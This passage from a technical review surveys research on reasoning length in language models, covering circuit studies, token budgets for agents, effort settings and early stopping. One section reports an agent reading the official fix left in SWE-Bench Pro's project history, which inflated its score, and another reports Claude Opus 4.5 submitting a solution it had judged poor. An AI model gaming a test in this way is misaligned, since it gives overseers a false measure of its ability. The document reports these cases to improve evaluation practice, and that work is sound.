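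The circuits largely overlapped. The researchers found that every head used in the reasoning mode was also used with reasoning off, when the model used many additional heads as well. They then set the output of five to ten of these additional heads to zero or halved it. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
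| Reasoning on | 80.0% | 73.3% | 89.1% | 63.1% | 93.8% |
| Reasoning off | 30.0% | 13.3% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 81.4% |
| Off, heads removed | 36.6% | 20.0% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 83.6% |
| Off, heads halved | 20.0% | 23.3% | 56.6% | 51.0% | 81.8% |

Removing the heads raised four scores and lowered one, but the scores stayed far below those with reasoning on. The additional heads therefore don't explain why the model does worse with reasoning off. Each AIME test has 30 questions, so the gains there amount to two questions. With up to 64 attempts per question on AIME 2024, the unmodified model did slightly better than the altered ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the additional heads help the model explore more varied solutions.

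Removal experiments on other models show how hard such results are to interpret. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing heads that had appeared with reasoning training lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing such heads raised it from 40.0% to 53.3%, and so did removing heads found only in the base model's circuit. If removing either group helps equally, the gain is weak evidence of what those heads do.

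Two features of the study probably make the circuits look more alike. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still averaged more than 4,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem when Wang and colleagues tested it, so the study is closer to comparing long reasoning with medium reasoning than with none. The circuits also come from sample openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem", so they may describe the start of a response better than what happens thousands of tokens later. The overlap is reasonable evidence that this model has no separate set of reasoning heads, but it isn't evidence against differences later in the trace.

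### Hidden-state paths and the effect of length

Another approach follows the hidden state, the list of numbers a layer computes for each token, as the trace grows. Treating each list as a point in space turns the trace into a path. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared the paths of six reasoning models with those of similar models without reasoning training. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once.

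Their main measure is directness:

directness = straight-line distance from start to end / total distance along the path

Directness ranges from 0 for a path that returns to its starting point to 1 for a straight path. Longer paths tend to score lower even if nothing else about them changes. If every step were one unit long in a random direction, a path of T steps would end about √T units from its start, so its directness would be about 1/√T, or 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Models write more on hard problems, so scores that aren't corrected for length make their reasoning on those problems look more wandering than it is.

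To correct for this, the researchers predicted directness from the logarithm of trace length, separately for each model and layer, and subtracted the prediction. They then calculated the rank correlation between the remainder and problem difficulty, which they estimated from the success rates of 32 models. In programming, the median correlation for the reasoning models went from −0.73 to +0.41 after the correction, meaning that harder problems tended to have more direct paths once length was accounted for.

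| Median correlation after correction | Reasoning models | Models without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two kinds of model differed clearly only in programming. The difference was already visible in the first tenth of the trace. It remained when the researchers looked at correct and incorrect answers separately and when they corrected for length in other ways, though its size varied with the correction.

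The reasoning models' advantage in ability was also by far the largest in programming. In mathematics, four of the six comparison models were at least as capable as their reasoning counterparts, by the study's estimates. The more direct paths may therefore reflect greater competence at hard programming problems rather than a distinct way of reasoning. The researchers tried to alter the paths by changing the hidden state along a direction linked to difficulty, but this had no consistent effect, so the cause is unknown.

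Like Venhoff's study, this one compares models with different weights. Its correction for length is still useful for comparing two conditions of one model, where the lengths differ by design. But a fitted correction only works if both conditions include traces of similar length. If every short trace has 100 tokens and every long one has 10,000, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of length from the effect of the condition.

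### Whether typical reasoning behaviours predict correct answers

The behaviours that make a trace look thoughtful are not always the ones that go with correct answers. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 small models, some trained to reason and some not. For each behaviour they calculated

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

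Hard questions could cause both hesitation and wrong answers, so the researchers also sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces for the same problem. The table shows four of the behaviours, with frequencies as ranges across six tests and lifts in percentage points for text-only models.

| Behaviour | Frequency in reasoning models | Frequency in other models | Lift, all questions | Lift within a question, reasoning on |
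|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | About the same in both | About the same in both | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models express uncertainty much more often than other models, but this has almost no link to accuracy when comparing answers to the same question. In the same comparison, self-correction is linked to a gain in accuracy nearly as large as that for well-judged confidence, so the paper's title describes self-correction poorly. Models probably correct themselves more on hard questions, which hides some of the benefit when results are pooled across questions.

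The confidence figures need particular caution because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the traces. It may have labelled a confident trace as well reasoned partly because the trace's answer was right. Comparing traces for the same question doesn't remove this problem.

One sign of self-correction is reaching the right answer after an error. Among traces with at least one detected failure, such as an invalid inference, reasoning models reached the right answer 40.8% of the time on MATH-500, compared with 17.8% for other models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, reasoning models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that LogiQA2 rewards quick recognition of an argument's form, which leaves less for long reasoning to correct.

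A study of single traces helps to explain why more of a behaviour isn't always better. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) found that the router's choices differ between planning, calculating, checking and other behaviours. Each behaviour tended to use the same experts in mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. So the same model uses somewhat different components within a trace, depending on the behaviour.

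Suppressing experts associated with planning shortened the output in all 16 combinations of four models and four tests, by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen experts usually made the output longer. In three of the models, 82% to 88% of planning sentences came after the first answer, where they mostly started another round of checking. Much of a long trace in these three models therefore repeats behaviours they had already used to reach their first answer.

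### An experiment that would isolate length

Most of this evidence comes from small open models and mathematical tasks. The largest model these studies examined internally has 120 billion parameters, and outside researchers lack the access they would need to examine closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The results on base and reasoning models reflect differences in training rather than reasoning length, and even the comparison of attention heads in a model with the same weights didn't keep visible reasoning to a minimum.

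Activation patching comes closer to isolating length. The experimenter copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 25 tasks, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with instructions to give only the answer. They copied hidden states from the step-by-step run, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. On average, 17% of the copied states produced the correct answer in one model and 28% in the other.

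They then built a direction for each question from the hidden states that worked and those that didn't. Turning the short run's hidden state to that direction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned step by step. The output averaged 19 tokens, compared with 197 for the full trace.

This result doesn't mean that the model could have scored 85% with short reasoning. The researchers used the correct answer to decide which states had worked, so each direction may carry information about that answer. An average direction for a whole task, which can't contain the answer to each question, gave no improvement. On arithmetic, the altered model also wrote brief working before it answered.

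Two smaller studies show which controls are worth adding. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied attention head outputs from a long reasoning run into a short one, using a model with half a billion parameters. Copying one head at a time had little effect, but copying many together moved the short run towards the long one. Outputs from a different question had a weaker effect, and random values did not reproduce it. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) found that swapping internal features helped a model with 2.8 billion parameters but not one with 70 million. Their reasoning prompt contained three worked examples and the other prompt had none, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of reasoning.

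A better experiment would test one model on the same questions at three assigned reasoning lengths: a bare answer, a few steps and a long trace. It would include recall and language tasks as well as mathematics, and a filler control matched in length to the long trace.

The experimenter would then compare the components at matching points, such as the same multiplication in a short trace and a long one, or the first token of the answer in every condition. Comparing whole traces would mix up the effect of length with the effect of how much of the trace is planning and checking. The experimenter should choose which states to copy between runs using a rule fixed on other questions, without using the correct answer to the question being tested.

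Experiments that remove a component need to measure the effect on single steps, with the preceding text held fixed, as well as the loss of accuracy on the whole trace. Whole-trace accuracy alone can mislead because errors accumulate. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, removing some attention heads lowers this to 99%, and the model never corrects its errors. Accuracy then falls from 99% to 90% on a 10-step trace, and from 90% to 37% on a 100-step trace. The heads seem far more important to long reasoning, even though they do the same job in both traces. If the same heads matter equally for the same step at every length, the model is using the same mechanism for longer. If some heads matter for that step only in long traces, and removing equally many random heads has no such effect, length has changed the mechanism.

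## Setting token budgets for agents and scaffolds

An agent is a model that works through a task in a scaffold. An agent repairing a program may take a hundred turns, with a separate reasoning trace on each. Every tool result goes into the prompt for the next turn, so later steps depend on those results as well as on the model's own text. Some results, such as the output of a failed test, contain information the model could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

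An agent usually uses most of its token budget rereading, because the model reads the history again on every turn and the budgets in this section count those input tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. They allowed at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per turn, so most of the total must be history. An agent with a budget of 10 million tokens therefore usually generates far fewer than 10 million reasoning tokens.

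McFadyen's scaffold summarised the older turns once the history passed 130,000 tokens. By default, OpenAI's programming tool Codex does this before the history reaches 272,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI, even though the GPT-5.6 models can read 1.05 million. If the summary leaves something out, the agent has to find it again or do without it.

Long runs also depend on skills that a single question barely tests, such as planning, keeping track of progress, checking work and recovering from errors. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that until late 2025 larger token budgets rarely helped on cybersecurity tasks because many models were weak at these skills. The research non-profit METR (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.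 On another task, which allowed only a few queries, the model used most of them in a script that never printed the results. An agent can fail in these ways even if it could do each step of the task.

### How the AI Security Institute varied the budget

McFadyen and colleagues studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of them (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on the five main benchmarks. For the two cyber benchmarks, they reused results from earlier AISI tests, which covered ten models on one benchmark and five on the other.

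| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Jobs at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
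| Cyber CTFs | Self-contained security tasks | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One long simulated network exercise with 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

In the main experiment, every model ran at a high effort setting and made five attempts at each task in each of two feedback conditions. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the agent received a prompt to refine it or try a substantially different approach. The run ended if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

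In the no-feedback condition, the agent received only the message "Your answer has been saved" after a submission. In the oracle condition, it was told whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cyber results come from a setup close to the oracle condition.

### The performance curve and its slope

A performance curve shows how much of a benchmark the agent has solved by each point in its token use. For run i, let s be the best score it ever reaches (1 or 0 on most benchmarks) and κ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

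Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (S₁(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

where N is the number of runs. The slope at the cap compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1.

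Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens each. Five runs succeed, after 0.3, 0.8, 2, 4 and 7 million tokens, and the other five fail. The success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 50% at 10 million. The last doubling, from 5 to 10 million tokens, adds 10 percentage points. Since log10(2) is about 0.30, the slope at the cap is 10/0.30, or about 33 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

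Without the success at 7 million, the slope would be zero. The real data have a milder version of this problem. Each model made 60 runs on FrontierMath in each condition, so one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 5.5, well above the threshold. On TerminalBench, with 430 runs, two late successes are enough to exceed it. A model can therefore be classed as still improving at the cap because of one or two runs.

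The curve also uses the same long runs for every budget, which takes much less compute than running the agent separately at each one. METR (2026) points out that the two methods give the same results only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent told it has 1 million tokens may choose a quicker approach than one told it has 10 million.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

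To see what ordinary tests miss, McFadyen and colleagues converted the limits in published evaluations into tokens and measured how much the score rose between each limit and their own cap. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
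| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose only 1.3 points because its token budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the score improved nearly as fast as FrontierMath's. TerminalBench's typical budget is the top of a range that starts at 0.9 million tokens, so many published tests probably stop at much smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

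The two large gains varied between models, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure also rests on only 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training. HealthBench is the clearest example of larger budgets not helping, since all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the grading hid improvements or the scaffold was a poor fit.

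Readers of published scores often can't tell where on the curve a result lies. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 57 no cap on turns.

### Repeated submission and feedback

Letting the agent submit again raised the score on all five main benchmarks. The gain from the first submission to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

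Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without feedback. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback did not significantly affect whether an agent eventually succeeded, but on TerminalBench agents reached 90% of their gain by the fifth submission with feedback and needed up to 14 submissions without it.

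An oracle score comes from runs in which the agent learns whether its answer is correct, so it can rule out wrong answers and stop when it finds the right one. Ordinary use seldom provides this feedback, because users rarely ask questions they can already answer. The setup is more realistic for work that comes with an automatic check, such as a program with a full set of tests or a formal proof.

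The no-feedback scoring is also more lenient than ordinary use, because a run succeeds if any submission is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Testers who want to know what a user would receive should score only the last submission, since counting any correct one measures what the model can find.

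### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, because it needs fewer tokens, or because it succeeds more often on the same tasks. McFadyen and colleagues separate these as reach, efficiency and reliability. A task is within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it, which excludes most lucky successes. For those tasks, efficiency is the number of output tokens in a successful run, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed.

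The table converts their fitted estimates into the change from the oldest to the newest model, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, points | Output tokens per success | Reliability, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
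| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability on five of the six. Efficiency is harder to compare because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model could solve, the token savings remained on the four benchmarks that had shown them, though FrontierMath had too few such tasks to check.

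When comparing two versions of a model, a small token budget will hide much of the newer version's advantage if that advantage lies in hard tasks that take many tokens. AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model on cyber tasks, AISI found a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

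A small budget can still be sensible for tracking progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps its 2.5-million-token cap so that results stay comparable over time, even though the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated.

### One long run or several short ones

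McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel compute. They asked how many tasks the agent would solve if it used a fixed total budget in one run or split it evenly across ten. With ten runs, a task counted as solved if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
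| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Separate attempts helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where one attempt needs few tokens. On the other three, an agent has to explore files or run calculations before it can make progress, so ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was near the cap. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

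The HealthBench gain is probably too large. A language model graded those answers, and its scores were often wrong by more than 0.2 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The ten-run score depends on the best of ten grades, which favours upward errors. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they go up about as often as down, but equal frequency doesn't make them cancel when only the best grade counts. If a grader wrongly passed a bad answer 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of ten bad answers would pass 65% of the time. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

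All the ten-run figures also hold only if someone can recognise the successful run. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on its benchmark, *General AgentBench*, and found that they often generated a right answer but failed to select it. Their performance also levelled off as serial runs got longer.

### Cyber tasks and human working time

In AISI's tests of self-contained cyber tasks, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains get steadily more expensive, although an average run at the 50-million cap cost only about $10.

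The longest tasks are the first to suffer from a small budget. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, for 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is approximately

tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If one task takes a person ten times as long as another, an agent will need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. As a rough guide, AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the five-to-tenfold ratio, so they are too rough for setting an exact budget. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

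The data can include only tasks that some agent solved within its token budget. Long tasks that need more tokens than that are missing, so the fitted line may underestimate how many tokens long tasks require. Individual tasks also vary widely around the line.

### Telling a true plateau from an artificial one

A performance curve can go flat because the agent has reached its limit or because something ended its run early. The formula gives the same result in both cases, since a run that has ended keeps the same score at every larger budget. Suppose a tester allows 10 million tokens but sets a cap of 50 turns, which ends every run by 3 million tokens. The curve will be flat from 3 million onwards and its slope at 10 million will be zero, even though no agent used the remaining 7 million.

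The tester should therefore record why each run ended and plot how many runs were still running at each token count. In McFadyen's no-feedback condition, every HealthBench run ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, so a higher token cap alone would have changed nothing. On TerminalBench, about 34% of runs used up their tokens, and some of those might have succeeded with a larger budget. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents whose tools can change, separates runs that hit its 100-action limit from runs where the agent gave up. If many runs hit a turn cap or a time limit, raising that limit and rerunning them will show whether the limit caused the plateau.

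A score curve that is still rising at the token cap can also mislead, because a larger budget may barely change the result. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in Claude Code, its score hadn't clearly levelled off. The agent had access to its remaining token count, and one worry was that agents short of tokens rush to submit just before the limit. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the estimated time horizon barely changed.

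Poor memory is harder to detect, because the agent keeps working. One warning sign is that it reopens files after a summary or retries something that has already failed. The tester can let the history grow longer before the scaffold summarises it, or give the agent a file for notes, and see whether the score rises. A longer history has a drawback, because Rodionov and colleagues found that long prompts make models reason less.

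Faults in the scaffold can also use up a budget. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that three scaffolds started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the agents spent many turns on import errors. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents kept trying to download things and produced far more text. A larger token budget would not have fixed either problem.

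All these checks require repeated runs, because the same agent's costs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), and one run may hit a limit that the next never approaches. A plateau is more likely to be real if it persists with higher limits and a different scaffold, and if most failed runs end with tokens left. Even then, plateaus may mean different things. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the ability, while Anthropic's later Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

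### When higher effort lowers an agent's score

An agent that reasons less per turn may take more turns, so the whole run can be longer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting. With reasoning off, the agent averaged 21.5 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. It therefore used more tokens in total with reasoning off. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar shift in Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3. On two benchmarks, it wrote about 12 times as many tokens in replies and tool calls with reasoning off as at low effort.

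Some 2026 results show higher effort lowering scores, but the evidence is often weak. On Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. They ran each task only once per setting. In a check with four runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

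Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi-K3's average success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, with no measurable further gain at max. Max effort used 81% of its extra tokens on tasks whose outcome didn't change.

Longer reasoning may hurt an agent's performance by delaying its actions when the environment keeps changing. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents on the video game League of Legends in real time. GPT-6 Astra's task success fell by a third between low and high reasoning effort, while its response time more than doubled. However, the test has only 36 tasks and doesn't isolate the effect of delay. A second model's response time also didn't rise steadily with effort.

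The benefit of higher effort varies widely. In *ScrambleToolBench*, where the tools changed during the test, higher effort raised one agent's completion rate from 10% to 90%. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini correctly left code that needed no repair alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest. That difference was within the margin of error, and changing the prompt helped more than raising effort.

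A model can score higher at higher effort by finding the answer instead of working it out. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, the project's history can contain the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Testers need to block access to existing solutions before comparing effort levels.

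## Choosing reasoning length question by question

Most tests mix questions that need different amounts of reasoning. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, GPT-5 answered 1,037 law school admission questions with reasoning on and with it off. Reasoning corrected 38 answers and made three correct ones wrong. If a method could have identified those 38 questions in advance, it could have skipped reasoning on the other 96% and scored 99.1%, compared with 98.8% for reasoning on every question.

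### Routing before any reasoning

A router predicts from the question whether reasoning will help, then turns reasoning on or off. The simplest kind prompts a model to judge whether the question needs reasoning. Another kind leaves the reasoning block empty, lets the model begin an answer, and measures the entropy of that answer's token probabilities. If the entropy is high, meaning the probabilities are widely spread, the router turns reasoning on.

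*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several such signals on models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on GPQA-Diamond. The last column, calculated from the first two rows, is the expected accuracy if the model skipped reasoning on the same share of questions, chosen at random.

| Routing signal | Reasoning skipped | Tokens | Accuracy | Random routing |
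|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always reason | 0% | 8,447 | 47.5% | – |
| None, never reason | 100% | 688 | 19.2% | – |
| Model's stated confidence | 54.5% | 4,093 | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Model's view of whether to reason | 20.7% | 6,925 | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Entropy of a trial answer | 26.8% | 6,693 | 48.0% | 39.9% |

The two routers that asked the model did no better than chance. The entropy router kept full accuracy with a fifth fewer tokens, but it needs the model's output probabilities, which many developers don't provide. It also saved almost no tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model. With the reasoning block closed in advance, that model still wrote 6,576 tokens per question, compared with 6,690 with reasoning on.

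A router typically fails on a hard question that looks easy. It runs before the model has done any work on the question, so nothing can correct the mistake.

### Stopping partway through

An early-stopping method checks the trace as the model writes it. Tan and colleagues describe several rules, which share the same loop:

1. Let the model reason for a fixed number of tokens, or until it writes a word such as "wait".
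2. Add text that makes it give a trial answer.
3. Stop if the last few trial answers agree, or if the model's confidence in the latest one passes a threshold.
4. Otherwise, remove the trial answer and continue the trace.

One confidence measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, its confidence is √(0.99 × 0.90), or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.95, the model would continue reasoning.

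In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much early stopping could save. They ran six open-weight models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and collected 16 traces per question. They cut each trace at intervals averaging roughly 256 tokens and forced 16 answers at every cut. They then calculated the best result that each type of stopping method could achieve with access to all these outcomes. With full reasoning, the models scored 72.3%.

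| What an ideal method can choose | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | About 73% |
| A token cap for each question | 35.0% | About 76% |
| A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | About 81% |

The ordering is certain, because each type of method can make every choice that the one above it can. The size of the advantage in the last row is less certain, because picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the ideal method's accuracy through luck. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 50% at all of 20 cuts and each cut is measured with 16 answers, the best cut will have a measured accuracy of about 73% on average.

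The study's own check shows signs of this problem. With four answers per cut, full reasoning was 11.1 percentage points less accurate than the best cut. With 16, the gap fell to 9.0 points, and more answers would probably shrink it further. The gap was largest, at 17 points, on GPQA-Diamond, where four answer options make lucky guesses common.

Guan and colleagues also tested one real method of each type, and all three performed worse than their ideal versions. When early stopping fails, it is usually because the model stopped at a stable wrong answer that it would later have corrected. Early stopping, like a truncation test, usually requires open weights.

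### Combining several short attempts

Instead of choosing when to stop one trace, a system can run several short ones and return the most common answer. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models the accuracy of one attempt with a cap of g tokens as

accuracy(g) = p_max × φ(g)

where p_max is the accuracy with unlimited tokens and φ(g) is the share of it that the model reaches by g. The model assumes that a higher cap never lowers accuracy, which isn't true of tasks such as the board-game question.

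A tester with 12,000 tokens could spend them all on one attempt that is right 80% of the time, or take a majority vote over three independent attempts of 4,000 tokens each. If each short attempt is right with probability p, at least two are right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is 84% if p is 0.75 and 78% if p is 0.70, compared with 80% for the long attempt. If p is 0.40 and the wrong attempts agree with each other, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%. Attempts by one model also tend to share mistakes, so voting over them gains less than voting over independent ones would.

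Voting needs only the final answers, but they must be comparable. For programs or long written answers, another method must select the best attempt. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested selection with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions about expert science, programming and images. A single attempt scored 48.3%. With four attempts, at least one was right on 60.5% of the questions, but reranking the attempts scored only 49.8% and aggregating them scored 53.7%. These attempts were full-length, so the results show how selection can fail but don't measure what short attempts can achieve. Think@n, described earlier, selects attempts using the model's internal state.

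### OptimalThinkingBench and trained length control

*OptimalThinkingBench* tests for too much and too little reasoning together. Its easy half has 1,460 simple questions, such as the length of a one-metre rod in centimetres. A correct answer earns one point, minus a thousandth for each reasoning token, with a minimum of zero. The hard half has 610 logic, algorithm and mathematics problems, scored on accuracy alone. If E and H are the scores on the easy and hard halves, the final score is

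2 × E × H / (E + H)

which stays low unless both are high. The table shows results for four of the 33 models.

| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 16.3 | 47.7 | 24.3 |
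| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 95.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |

The best score, o3's 71.1, dates from 2025. Nobody appears to have published newer scores for models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Scoring on the easy half counts only tokens inside the reasoning block, so a model can write long working in its visible reply without losing points. The benchmark also leaves out most questions of middling difficulty. It includes an easy question only if a model without reasoning answered it correctly eight times out of eight, and a hard task only if a small reasoning model clearly beat a much larger one without reasoning. These two groups should be fairly easy for a router to tell apart. Yet averaged over the Qwen3 models, a router built for this kind of choice scored 46.9, while reasoning only on the hard half would have scored 61.2.

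Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to control its own reasoning length, by making the reward depend on the number of tokens as well as the answer. This requires access to the weights and many questions with checkable answers. L1, a method that trains a model to meet a length target, cut Qwen3-8B's output on the hard half from 13,858 tokens to 4,867, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 34.6%.

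AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose whether to reason, did better with a 7-billion-parameter model. Reasoning on the easy half fell from 1,172 tokens to 211, while accuracy on the hard half rose from 23.6% to 25.4%. Outside mathematics, reasoning length fell by 37% instead of 82%, so what the model learned was partly specific to its training questions.

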